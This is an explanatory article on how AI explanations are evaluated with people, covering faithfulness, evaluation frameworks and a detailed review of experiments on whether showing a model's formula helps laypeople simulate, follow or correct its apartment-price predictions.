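# Human-centred evaluation of AI explanations: how user expertise, interface and time pressure change judgements of interpretability

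## What AI explanations are and how they are evaluated

An AI explanation is information, meant for people to use, about why a machine-learning model produced a particular output or how the model works in general. A loan applicant may want one to contest a refusal, a doctor to decide whether to follow a suggested diagnosis, and an engineer to find a fault. Because explanations are meant to help people understand or act, researchers test them on people. This is called human-centred evaluation. Its results are harder to generalise than a model's accuracy score. The same explanation might help a credit analyst with an hour to spare and mislead a customer who skims it on a phone, so judgements of interpretability may depend on the reader's expertise, the interface and the time available as well as the explanation's content.

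### One refused loan, explained four ways

Here, a model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a number or a label. Training sets the function's internal values using past cases. For example, a bank supplies the records of earlier borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and an algorithm adjusts the values until the outputs fit those records reasonably well. The trained model then returns a prediction for a new applicant, and the bank compares it with a threshold to make a decision.

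Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe an applicant aged 32 who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and does not get her loan. Suppose that she also has one existing loan, and that the bank's model is very simple (the formula is invented for illustration, with income and balance in thousands of dollars):

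score = income + 2 × balance − 8 × existing loans

The bank lends at 70 points or more. Her score is 50 + 8 − 8 = 50, so the bank turns her down.

One way to explain the refusal is to give her the formula, so that she can redo the sum for herself or anyone else. A model is transparent if the user can see its internal workings, and a black box if not. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term "interpretable model" for models like this one, whose logic is explicit by design and small enough for a human to follow. They separate these from post-hoc methods, which explain a model that already exists. Nobody yet knows how to make many modern models, including large language models, interpretable by design, so a post-hoc method is often the only way to explain them.

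A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, works this way. Each contribution is measured against a point of comparison, such as the average applicant. If the average applicant earns $60,000, has $10,000 in the bank and also has one loan, the average score is 72, and the applicant's shortfall of 22 points splits into −10 for income, −12 for balance and 0 for existing loans. Her loan lowers her score by eight points, but its contribution is 0 because the average applicant's loan has the same effect. Changing the comparison can change the stated reasons. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) reports a case study on real credit data in which comparing with similar applicants, instead of the average one, removed the loan amount from the reasons for refusal and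 made annual income the main reason.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000, she would have got the loan (50 + 28 − 8 = 70). This form of explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which uses the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have succeeded with £45,000. There is usually more than one counterfactual, and here an income of $70,000 would also have been enough. According to the 2017 paper, several different counterfactuals may help more than the single nearest one.

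The bank could also point to a similar past case, such as an applicant with $52,000 in income, $3,000 in the account and one loan, whom it also refused at 50 points. The reader must still work out which similarities matter. In *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, a similar example need only resemble the case at hand and may have the same outcome or a different one, while a counterfactual example must have a different outcome. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared examples, attributions, counterfactuals and rule-based explanations in a loan-approval experiment with 288 participants.

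### Faithfulness

All four explanations above are true of the formula, but an explanation can also be false. If the bank added a text generator trained on letters by human loan officers, it might produce the sentence "Unfortunately your credit history is too short." This would be clear and polite but false, since the formula has no term for credit history. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, whoever reads it. Interpretability is how far a model can be explained or presented in terms that a human understands. The two can differ, since a complete printout of a model with a million coefficients would be faithful but not interpretable.

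Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking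 highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. In erasure tests, they delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends another test for finding faults in text classifiers, in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, check that the model uses it, and see whether the explanation ranks it near the top. In the loan case, they could train a model on records in which a postcode gives away the answer, then look for the postcode in the explanation. Each test is a proxy with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. A method can pass one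 test and fail another, and Moshkovitz and colleagues trace some long-running disputes in the field to this.

Faithfulness is also not enough to make an explanation useful. A counterfactual may be accurate but no help to the applicant if it requires her to be ten years younger. People also read more into a true explanation than it contains. In an example from Günther and colleagues, the applicant plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference. Both assumptions are correct for the formula above, but either could be wrong for a complicated model, and she could not tell from the explanation. Günther and colleagues also trained a decision tree on German credit data. The counterfactual for one applicant was to build up savings of 100 marks, but this would work only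 if the applicant did not also open a checking account.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework

Most of this research describes its tests in vocabulary from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or to present it, in terms that a person can understand. They objected that researchers mostly judged interpretability by intuition. Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as short decision trees, and then optimise within that class. This may be reasonable, but it gives no way to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few past cases, or to find out whether every application needs the same kind of interpretability.

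Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems do not need explaining. Postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance run without human intervention, either because errors have no serious consequences or because long study and use have given people good grounds for trust. They consider explanation necessary when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that something important is missing from the objective the model optimises or the tests it must pass. Engineers can quantify uncertainty, such as the error in a missile's estimated position, and calculate with it, but they cannot quantify a gap in the specification. A bank that wants a fair lending model may not be able to write down everything it means by fair, and even if it explicitly protects certain groups, it may have overlooked a bias that nobody thought of. Their other examples are scientific understanding, safety in systems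 too complex to test exhaustively, proxy goals (a clinical model that optimises cholesterol and ignores whether patients will take the pills), and trade-offs between goals such as privacy and accuracy. An explanation is one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

#### Three levels of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task, or on a close part of it. For the loan model, the bank's own officers would decide applications with and without the explanation, and the experimenter would count the errors they caught or the discriminatory refusals they prevented. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanation's benefit compared with a demanding baseline, the help officers would have got from an explanation written by a human colleague. This level of evaluation takes the most resources, since experts' time is scarce and the experiment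 must fit their work, but it gives direct evidence about how well the system serves its intended purpose.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. For example, laypeople recruited online might judge invented loan applicants. Experimenters can recruit more subjects for less money and control conditions that they could not control in a working bank. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of studying which explanations people understand best under severe time constraints. Such a test provides evidence about the general qualities of an explanation, but does not show whether loan officers would make better decisions with it.

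Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. It scores an explanation by a formal proxy, such as the number of inputs it mentions. It is cheap and quick, and it suits immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A low count shows that an explanation is short, but it is evidence that the explanation is understandable only if earlier experiments with people have shown that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

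Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a paper's claims should match its test, so a paper that promises to help loan officers should test loan officers or something close to it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that results from a simplified task can fail to carry over to a more realistic one. It tested the same explanations in both. Participants looked at photographs of meals with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI explained its answer by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 participants predicted the AI's answer. Of these, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates, and accuracy was 64% with both types of explanation. In the realistic task, 102 other participants gave their own answers, 65 of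 them with explanations. Of those 65, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredients. The simplified task had therefore produced the opposite preference and missed the difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to pay attention to the explanation, while judging the food does not.

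Evaluations designed to resemble real use may still mislead. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated an earlier study of online fraud detection without several simplifications that had made it less realistic. The conclusions changed drastically, and the new study found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods added anything useful.

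Most published work on explainable AI does not test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 128, or 0.7%, both mentioned human testing in the title or abstract and turned out to have done some. The method surely misses user studies that an abstract describes in other words, but Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined a narrower set of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 11% had user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. They used a language model to read the papers, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. Their count leaves out conferences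 on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The true share depends on which papers are included in the field, but it is a small minority on either count.

#### Three tests on people

For human-grounded work Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of test, and the loan case will do for all of them.

In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations of the same refusal, such as a counterfactual and an attribution, and pick the better one. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reports a test of this kind on loan decisions. A semi-factual is an explanation of the form "even if this had been different, the outcome would have been the same". Each participant saw 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two semi-factuals, one bare and one that mentioned a further supporting input. Participants preferred the fuller version by 69% to 31% for accepted loans and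 by 80% to 20% for rejected ones, which is clear evidence of preference but of nothing else. Forced choices are also easy to rig. Suh and colleagues found evaluations in which the rival explanation was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

Forward simulation asks a person to predict what the model will output for a given input. For example, suppose a new applicant has an income of $58,000, a balance of $9,000 and no loans. Someone with the formula can work out 58 + 18 = 76 and answer "approved". Someone who has only the first applicant's counterfactual must more or less guess. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong about whether the new applicant would repay.

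When people are asked to predict a model's output, an explanation of that same case ("refused because...") gives the answer away. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes one solution. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The improvement between rounds measures the explanation's value, though seeing the examples a second time might help a little by itself.

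Doshi-Velez and Kim first described counterfactual simulation as a task in which a person sees the input, the output and the explanation, and says what would have to change for the output to change. For the refused applicant, $10,000 more in the account is a correct answer. Later researchers mostly reverse the question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a definition in which the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. Suppose the applicant pays off her loan and raises her balance to $10,000. A reader of the attribution sees −12 for balance and 0 for loans, adds the 12 points back, arrives at 62 and predicts another refusal. The model gives 50 + 20 − 0 = 70 and approves her. The attribution led the reader to the wrong answer even though nothing in it was false. This kind of test can detect this effect because researchers compare accuracy with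 and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that the difference can be negative.

Both simulation tests, unlike the forced choice, have a right answer that comes from the model. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg, who rule out human opinion as a measure of faithfulness, can list forward simulation among the existing ways to check how well an explanation matches a model's decisions.

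### What might make one explanation better than another

Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask why an explanation that works in one setting might fail in another, and they offer two lists of possible factors, which they say are incomplete. One list covers the task. Its scope is global when the user wants to know the general pattern, such as what a bank rewards, and local when the user wants the reason for one decision. The area and severity of incompleteness describe which part of the problem is badly specified, and how badly. Someone vaguely curious about how self-driving cars make decisions needs a different explanation from someone checking listed situations in which a car might leave the road. Time constraints describe how long the user has. Decisions at a hospital bedside are more like moderating abusive social media posts than like biological research in this respect, because both have to be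 quick, while a scientist may have days.

The remaining task factor is user expertise, which affects how people group information into cognitive chunks, units that a person handles as one item. A credit analyst may take in "debt-to-income ratio" as one chunk, while the applicant sees two numbers and a division. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

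The other list concerns the explanation method, and chunks are its basic unit.

| Factor | What can vary | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the chunks | Raw inputs, derived concepts or whole examples | "Balance", "financial cushion" or a past applicant |
| Number of chunks | How many the reader must handle | Three terms or thirty |
| Compositionality | Whether chunks have a structure, with new ones defined from old | Define "cushion" first, then use it in a rule |
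| Interactions between chunks | Linear or not, always in one direction or not | Each extra $1,000 adds two points, or helps only up to a limit |
| Uncertainty | Whether and how the explanation expresses it | "50 points" or "50, give or take 15" |

How would anyone find out whether these are the right factors? Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell records how well people did at that task with that method; one of their cells would hold the success of doctors who use a decision tree of depth less than four to identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Matrix factorisation, a technique familiar from film recommendations, then looks for a short list of numbers for each task *i* and each method *j* such that the products roughly reproduce the table:

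performance(i, j) ≈ uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + …

Each position in the lists is a latent factor. In an invented case with two factors, "needs a fast answer" and "needs logic that one can check in full", a telephone agent with thirty seconds per customer has the values (0.9, 0.1) and an auditor looking for discrimination has (0.1, 0.9). The counterfactual has the values (0.8, 0.3) and the full formula has (0.3, 0.9). For the agent, the counterfactual scores 0.75 and the formula 0.36; for the auditor, they score 0.35 and 0.84, so the better explanation depends on the user. In a real factorisation the factors would have no names, and researchers would have to guess what each one stood for and test the guess. Filling the table would also be very expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

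The two lists are Doshi-Velez and Kim's guesses at what the latent factors would turn out to be. In their 2017 paper, they hypothesised that expertise and time change which explanation works best, but reported no experiment on either. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, still call the factorisation a hypothesis. They propose skipping the discovery step by asking users what kind of explanation they require and designing the method to fit.

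Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) write that a human-grounded evaluation ideally "will depend only on the quality of the explanation", but a few pages later they expect the explanation people need to vary with who they are and how long they have. This tension affects every experiment of this kind. If quality depends on the explanation alone, a result from laypeople should also hold for loan officers, but if it varies with the reader, the result may not carry over. On a charitable reading, the two claims are compatible. Doshi-Velez and Kim explicitly want the test to be independent of whether the model's prediction is correct and whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of it. They do not list the reader, and they propose isolating expertise and time one by one in simplified experiments. On this reading, "quality" always means quality for some reader in some amount of time,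 so a study that does not record both reports its result incompletely.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) suggests that whether an explanation helps can depend on its reader. The study used counterfactual simulation to evaluate explanations, with five language models of different strengths as the readers. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves improved the weaker readers' predictions and worsened those of the stronger readers, apparently because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Every reader received the same explanations and the same test, but language models are a doubtful substitute for human readers such as loan officers.

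## Showing people the inside of a model: the apartment-price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated what apartments had sold for, most of them with help from a model. To test whether presentation matters, the researchers showed everyone with a model practically the same predictions but showed only some the formula behind them. A short formula made it much easier to work out what the model would predict, but did not reliably lead people to follow the model when that would have helped them. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula were also worse at correcting a large error by the model, even though the number that caused it was on their screens.

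### Interpretability as a latent property

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a latent property because nobody can adjust or measure it directly. Researchers have to infer it from its effects. A designer can change factors that influence it, such as the number of features (inputs) a model uses, the visibility of the model's workings or the layout of the interface. Researchers can then observe the outcomes it affects, such as whether people can simulate the model, follow its good predictions and catch its bad ones.

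Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a fact about people's behaviour, so even a formula with only two terms is interpretable only if it changes what people can do. This goes further than Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had already objected to researchers judging interpretability by intuition. It also means that the same model could be more interpretable with one interface than with another.

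If interpretability is a single latent property, its outcomes should mostly rise and fall together, just as a pupil who understands algebra better should do better on most algebra questions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues allow that a factor may affect different outcomes in different ways, and in their experiments transparency improved one outcome while worsening another. "Interpretability" may be a name for several properties, or catching errors may depend on other things as well, such as attention. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a designer who wants an interpretable model has to specify which outcome it is supposed to improve.

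### The design

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York and had sold between 2013 and 2015. Every participant saw the same eight features for each apartment: square footage, maintenance fee, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, total rooms, time on the market, distance from the subway, and distance from a school. The model used either all eight features or only the two best predictors, number of bathrooms and square footage. It was also either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box, with arrows showing which features went in but not how the model used them. Combining these two factors gave four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

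The clear two-feature group saw the following formula, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also explained in words in the instructions:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature formula kept these three numbers and added a coefficient for each of the other six features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues held the three numbers fixed while fitting the extra coefficients, so the two models mostly gave similar prices. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers then rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions agreed. This let them separate reactions to the presentation from reactions to the predictions. A bank that replaces a complicated model with a simple one usually cannot do this, because the predictions will usually change too.

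The first experiment had 1,250 participants, all American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each received $2.50. They trained on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price, so they had some chance to find out how good the model was. (The group with no model just estimated and learned the price.)

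Participants then saw twelve new apartments without feedback. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, which is a forward simulation test. They then saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Ten of the apartments were ordinary. The other two had odd layouts, and the model overpriced them. These two always came last because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

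Let *m* be the model's prediction, *uₘ* the participant's guess at that prediction, *uₐ* the participant's own estimate of the sale price, and *a* the actual price. The measures are

simulation error = |*m* − *uₘ*|

deviation = |*m* − *uₐ*|

prediction error = |*a* − *uₐ*|

For example, one test apartment, with one bedroom, one bathroom and 925 square feet, sold for $925,000. The model's rounded prediction was $1 million. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, sees the real prediction and then estimates that the apartment sold for $900,000. Her simulation error is $200,000, her deviation is $100,000 and her prediction error is $25,000.

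A small deviation is good only if the model is worth following. Over the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues count a small deviation there as beneficial. It may not be beneficial for every apartment, since the two-feature model underpriced one ordinary three-bedroom apartment by $560,000 and overpriced a two-bedroom one by $331,000.

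### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The formula would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom instead of three, so it adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. It has no term for bedrooms. The eight-feature formula has one, but it adds up the features separately, so each bathroom still adds $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. That formula gives $1,475,960, so both models showed a rounded price of $1.5 million. To avoid the error, a model would need a term that combines the two features, such as the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

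Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented this apartment because they could not find a real one that both models overpriced by the same amount. The invented apartment has no sale price, so they had to assume that $1.5 million was far too high. The assumption is reasonable, and participants without a model gave lower prices than those with one.

The other odd apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,190,000, 83% too high, and the eight-feature model predicted $1,099,550. The models' predictions differed even after rounding, so this apartment is less useful for comparing the groups.

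The researchers registered a hypothesis that the groups would differ on these apartments, without saying in which direction. Their intuition was that people with a clear model would have an advantage, since they could see the $350,000 per bathroom that caused the trouble. But they also recognised that people who understand a model better might follow it more.

### Simulating, following and correcting

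Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered all four experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The table gives the main preregistered comparisons, along with the transparency effect for the three-bathroom apartment in experiment 1. The statistics *t* and *F* compare a difference with the random variation in the data, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if presentation had no effect.

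| Experiment | People in the analysis | What changed | Simulation error: clear two-feature group against the other three | Deviation on ordinary apartments: clear two-feature against black-box eight-feature | Correcting the price of the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment: clear against black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Lower, *t*(994) = −12.06, *p* < 0.001 | No significant difference, *t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5 | Clear worse, *F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003 |
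| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Lower, *t*(594) = −10.41, *p* < 0.001 | No significant difference, *t*(594) = 0.49, *p* = 0.626 | Clear worse, *t*(594) = −4.16, *p* < 0.001 |
| 3 | 999 | Own estimates first | No simulation step | No significant difference, *t*(798) = −0.87, *p* = 0.384 | No significant difference, *t*(798) = −0.19, *p* = 0.847 |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only, with or without a warning | No simulation step | No such comparison | Without warning: clear worse, *t*(393) = −3.65, *p* < 0.001. With warning: no significant difference, *t*(401) = −0.004, *p* = 0.996 |

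The simulation result is the strongest. In experiment 1, the average simulation errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, on apartments that averaged about $1.2 million. This is unsurprising because someone with the two-feature formula can work out the model's prediction with only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction.

The preregistered test of how closely people followed the model could have missed a real effect smaller than $50,000, because the researchers chose the size of experiment 1 to detect a difference in deviation of at least that amount. That is a large difference compared with the deviations in experiment 3, where every group's average was between $123,000 and $142,000.

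It also compares a clear two-feature model with an eight-feature black box, so the groups differ in both transparency and number of features. If a visible formula and a larger number of features each make people deviate more from the model, the two effects cancel out. The paper's appendix separates the factors, and in experiment 1 transparency did affect deviation (*F*(1, 994) = 5.83, *p* = 0.016). Together with the other tests, this implies that people with a clear model followed it slightly less on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. The effect was in the same direction in experiment 2 (*p* = 0.069) but in the opposite direction in experiment 3. People did not follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but it would be too strong to conclude that transparency makes no difference to how closely people follow a model.

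On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the bad prediction. The average estimate in the clear two-feature group was $1.48 million, just under the model's prediction of $1.5 million.

Experiment 2 tested whether these results depended on New York's prices, which might be so unfamiliar to most Americans that they had no basis for disagreeing with a model. The researchers divided the prices by ten to match the US median and recruited 750 new people. The clear two-feature group's average for the three-bathroom apartment was now $146,000, against a prediction of $150,000. This time the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. They found no significant difference between the clear and black-box groups in how far people strayed from the model on the two-bathroom apartment (*p* = 0.069), and suggest that that apartment's layout may not have been unusual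 enough.

For ordinary apartments, having a model affected the accuracy of people's price estimates far more than how the model was presented. In experiment 1, people with a model made smaller prediction errors than people without one (*t*(1245) = 15.28, *p* < 0.001), though they would have done even better by copying its predictions. The largest difference between any two presentations was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. On the two-bathroom apartment, however, people with a model did worse than people without one (*t*(1245) = −7.99, *p* < 0.001).

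### Patterns that the researchers found afterwards

Some of the paper's most quotable results did not come from tests of preregistered hypotheses. They deserve less weight, because a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by chance.

In experiment 1, people with the clear two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on the five-point scale (*t*(994) = 4.27, *p* < 0.001). There was no significant difference in how closely the two groups followed the predictions. The difference in confidence did not replicate in experiment 2, which was identical apart from the prices (*t*(594) = 1.03, *p* = 0.303). The standardised effect fell from 0.23, which is already small, to 0.07. The two experiments therefore don't establish that transparency makes people more confident in a model without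 changing what they do, but they do give a reason to measure confidence and behaviour separately.

Another post-hoc pattern did appear in both experiments. The clear eight-feature group, which had the most information on its screens, did worst on three measures compared with the other groups. It was worst at simulating the model (*t*(994) = 7.96 in experiment 1 and *t*(594) = 7.23 in experiment 2, both *p* < 0.001), so people who saw all the coefficients predicted the model less well than people who saw none. Its price estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (*p* = 0.018 and *p* = 0.012) and the least accurate (*p* = 0.007 and *p* < 0.001), although the differences in accuracy were small in money terms. Transparency therefore helped people simulate the model with two features but hindered them with eight, so testing only one of these formulas would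 have led to the wrong general conclusion about transparency.

A third result is harder to interpret. For the two-bathroom apartment in experiment 1, transparency had no significant effect on deviation from the model, but people with a transparent model made larger prediction errors (*F*(1, 994) = 31.98, *p* < 0.001). If an estimate lies between the true price and the model's price, moving away from one means moving towards the other by the same amount, so an effect on one measure should also appear in the other. The measures can differ this much only if a fair number of estimates fell outside that range. I would therefore give more weight to the three-bathroom apartment, where the effect was the subject of a registered hypothesis and appeared again in two later experiments.

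### Giving one's own estimate first

Deviation cannot show whether the model changed anyone's mind. A participant who ends up at $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.5 million may have moved a long way towards it or may have thought $1.2 million from the start. Experiment 3 therefore used weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people take advice. With *u₁* for the estimate before seeing the model's prediction and *u₂* for the estimate afterwards,

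weight of advice = |*u₂* − *u₁*| / |*m* − *u₁*|

If the model predicts $1.5 million, someone who moves from $600,000 to $1.2 million has a weight of 600,000 / 900,000, or about 0.67. Someone who starts and stays at $1.2 million has a weight of 0, though both have a deviation of $300,000. Fully adopting the prediction gives 1, and moving halfway to it gives 0.5. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers excluded those cases. It also ignores direction, so a person who moves away from the prediction, from $1.2 million to $900,000, also scores 1.

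The measure works only if the model has not already influenced the first estimate. In a small pilot, people saw the model after each apartment. Those with the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing them (*t*(239) = −3.42, *p* < 0.001), presumably because they had learned the coefficients. In the main experiment, participants therefore priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final price.

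In the preregistered comparison, the clear two-feature and black-box eight-feature groups again did not differ significantly (*t*(819) = 1.27, *p* = 0.205). But in the appendix analysis, which separates transparency from the number of features, people gave more weight to clear models than to black boxes (*F*(1, 818) = 10.47, *p* = 0.001). The average weight was 0.64 in both clear groups and 0.55 in the black-box two-feature group. On ordinary apartments, then, people followed clear models slightly less than black boxes in experiment 1 but more in experiment 3.

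Another 197 people saw the black-box eight-feature display labelled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". They followed the predictions about as closely as people who thought the predictions came from a model. Earlier research found that people prefer advice from an algorithm when they know nothing about its quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this preference faded here as participants gained experience with the predictions.

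Surprisingly, people with a clear model were now no worse than people with a black box at correcting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment.

### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is information overload, by which they mean overload of visual attention rather than strain on working memory. A screen full of coefficients may draw attention away from the apartment, so that people fail to notice the three bathrooms. In experiment 3, people had already priced each apartment without any model on the screen, which gave them a chance to notice the apartment's layout.

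The other part is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number someone has just seen. In experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final price with their own guess at the model's prediction still in view. Those with the clear two-feature formula had guessed accurately, so they saw a figure near $1.5 million. Those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account. That assumption was wrong, but it gave them a more sensible number to start from. In experiment 3, everyone saw an estimate they had made before they were shown the model.

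This account fits the first three experiments, but the researchers devised it after seeing the results. Experiment 3 alone cannot establish that giving an estimate first protected people, because it also differed from the others in other ways. Its training phase had three apartments instead of ten and did not show the model's predictions, and there was no simulation step. Later researchers have tested the effects of estimating first and of display order more directly.

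Experiment 4 tested the explanation with 800 new participants. It removed the anchor by dropping the simulation step, and it used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a request below it to take this into consideration. The two odd apartments were the earlier one and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000.

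Without the message, people with a clear model again stayed closer to the model's excessive price for the 726-square-foot apartment (*t*(393) = −3.65, *p* < 0.001) and for the smaller one (*t*(395) = −3.51, *p* < 0.001). The message led people to correct the model more on both apartments (*t*(791) = −4.72 and *t*(795) = −5.00, both *p* < 0.001). Among people who saw the message, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly on either apartment (*p* = 0.996 and *p* = 0.101).

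The results without the message show that the effect does not require anchoring on a simulated guess, since nobody had made one. Anchoring may still have added to the effect in experiments 1 and 2.

The evidence for overload is less complete. A difference that is significant in one condition but not in another does not show that the effect differs between them. As a rough check, if the standard errors are similar with and without the message, the transparency effect changes by about 2.6 standard errors for the 726-square-foot apartment, which is convincing, but by only about 1.3 for the smaller one, which is not.

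The message both directed people's attention and told them to use what they noticed. People with a clear model may see the three bathrooms but find $1.5 million easier to accept because they can follow the arithmetic. If so, a message that casts doubt on the apartment would help them too. We would therefore expect the result of experiment 4 whether people were overloaded or persuaded by the arithmetic.

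Some evidence also counts against a simple version of overload. If the amount of information is the problem, people should have done worst on the three-bathroom apartment with the clear eight-feature display. But in experiments 1 and 2, where people with a clear model did worse, the clear two-feature group's average came closest to the bad price, although that group saw only three numbers from the formula. The difference between the two clear displays may be chance, as the interaction between transparency and number of features was not significant (*p* = 0.069 and *p* = 0.129), and anchoring could also explain it. However, experiment 4 had no such anchor and still found that people did worse with a clear model, using the same short formula. Either three extra numbers are enough to overload people, or the effect has another cause.

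Experiment 4 could not examine this because it left out the eight-feature model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained that the number of features had not seemed to matter much for catching errors. In experiment 3, however, it did affect how far people's predictions were from the model's for the three-bathroom apartment (*F*(1, 798) = 10.26, *p* = 0.001).

A more direct test would add irrelevant numbers to the black-box display until it was as crowded as the clear one. If overload is the cause, people who see it should start overlooking the bathrooms too. Eye-tracking or asking participants to think aloud would also help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no such evidence and cannot say whether people who corrected a price understood why the model had got it wrong.

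### What the design leaves open

All participants were laypeople. An estate agent might notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment whatever else was on the screen, and a statistician might look at the formula and ask what happens when bathrooms outnumber bedrooms. The researchers themselves read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and made up apartments to exploit this. Yet participants who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who could not. The researchers had expertise and were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another, and the experiments cannot show which of these differences matters.

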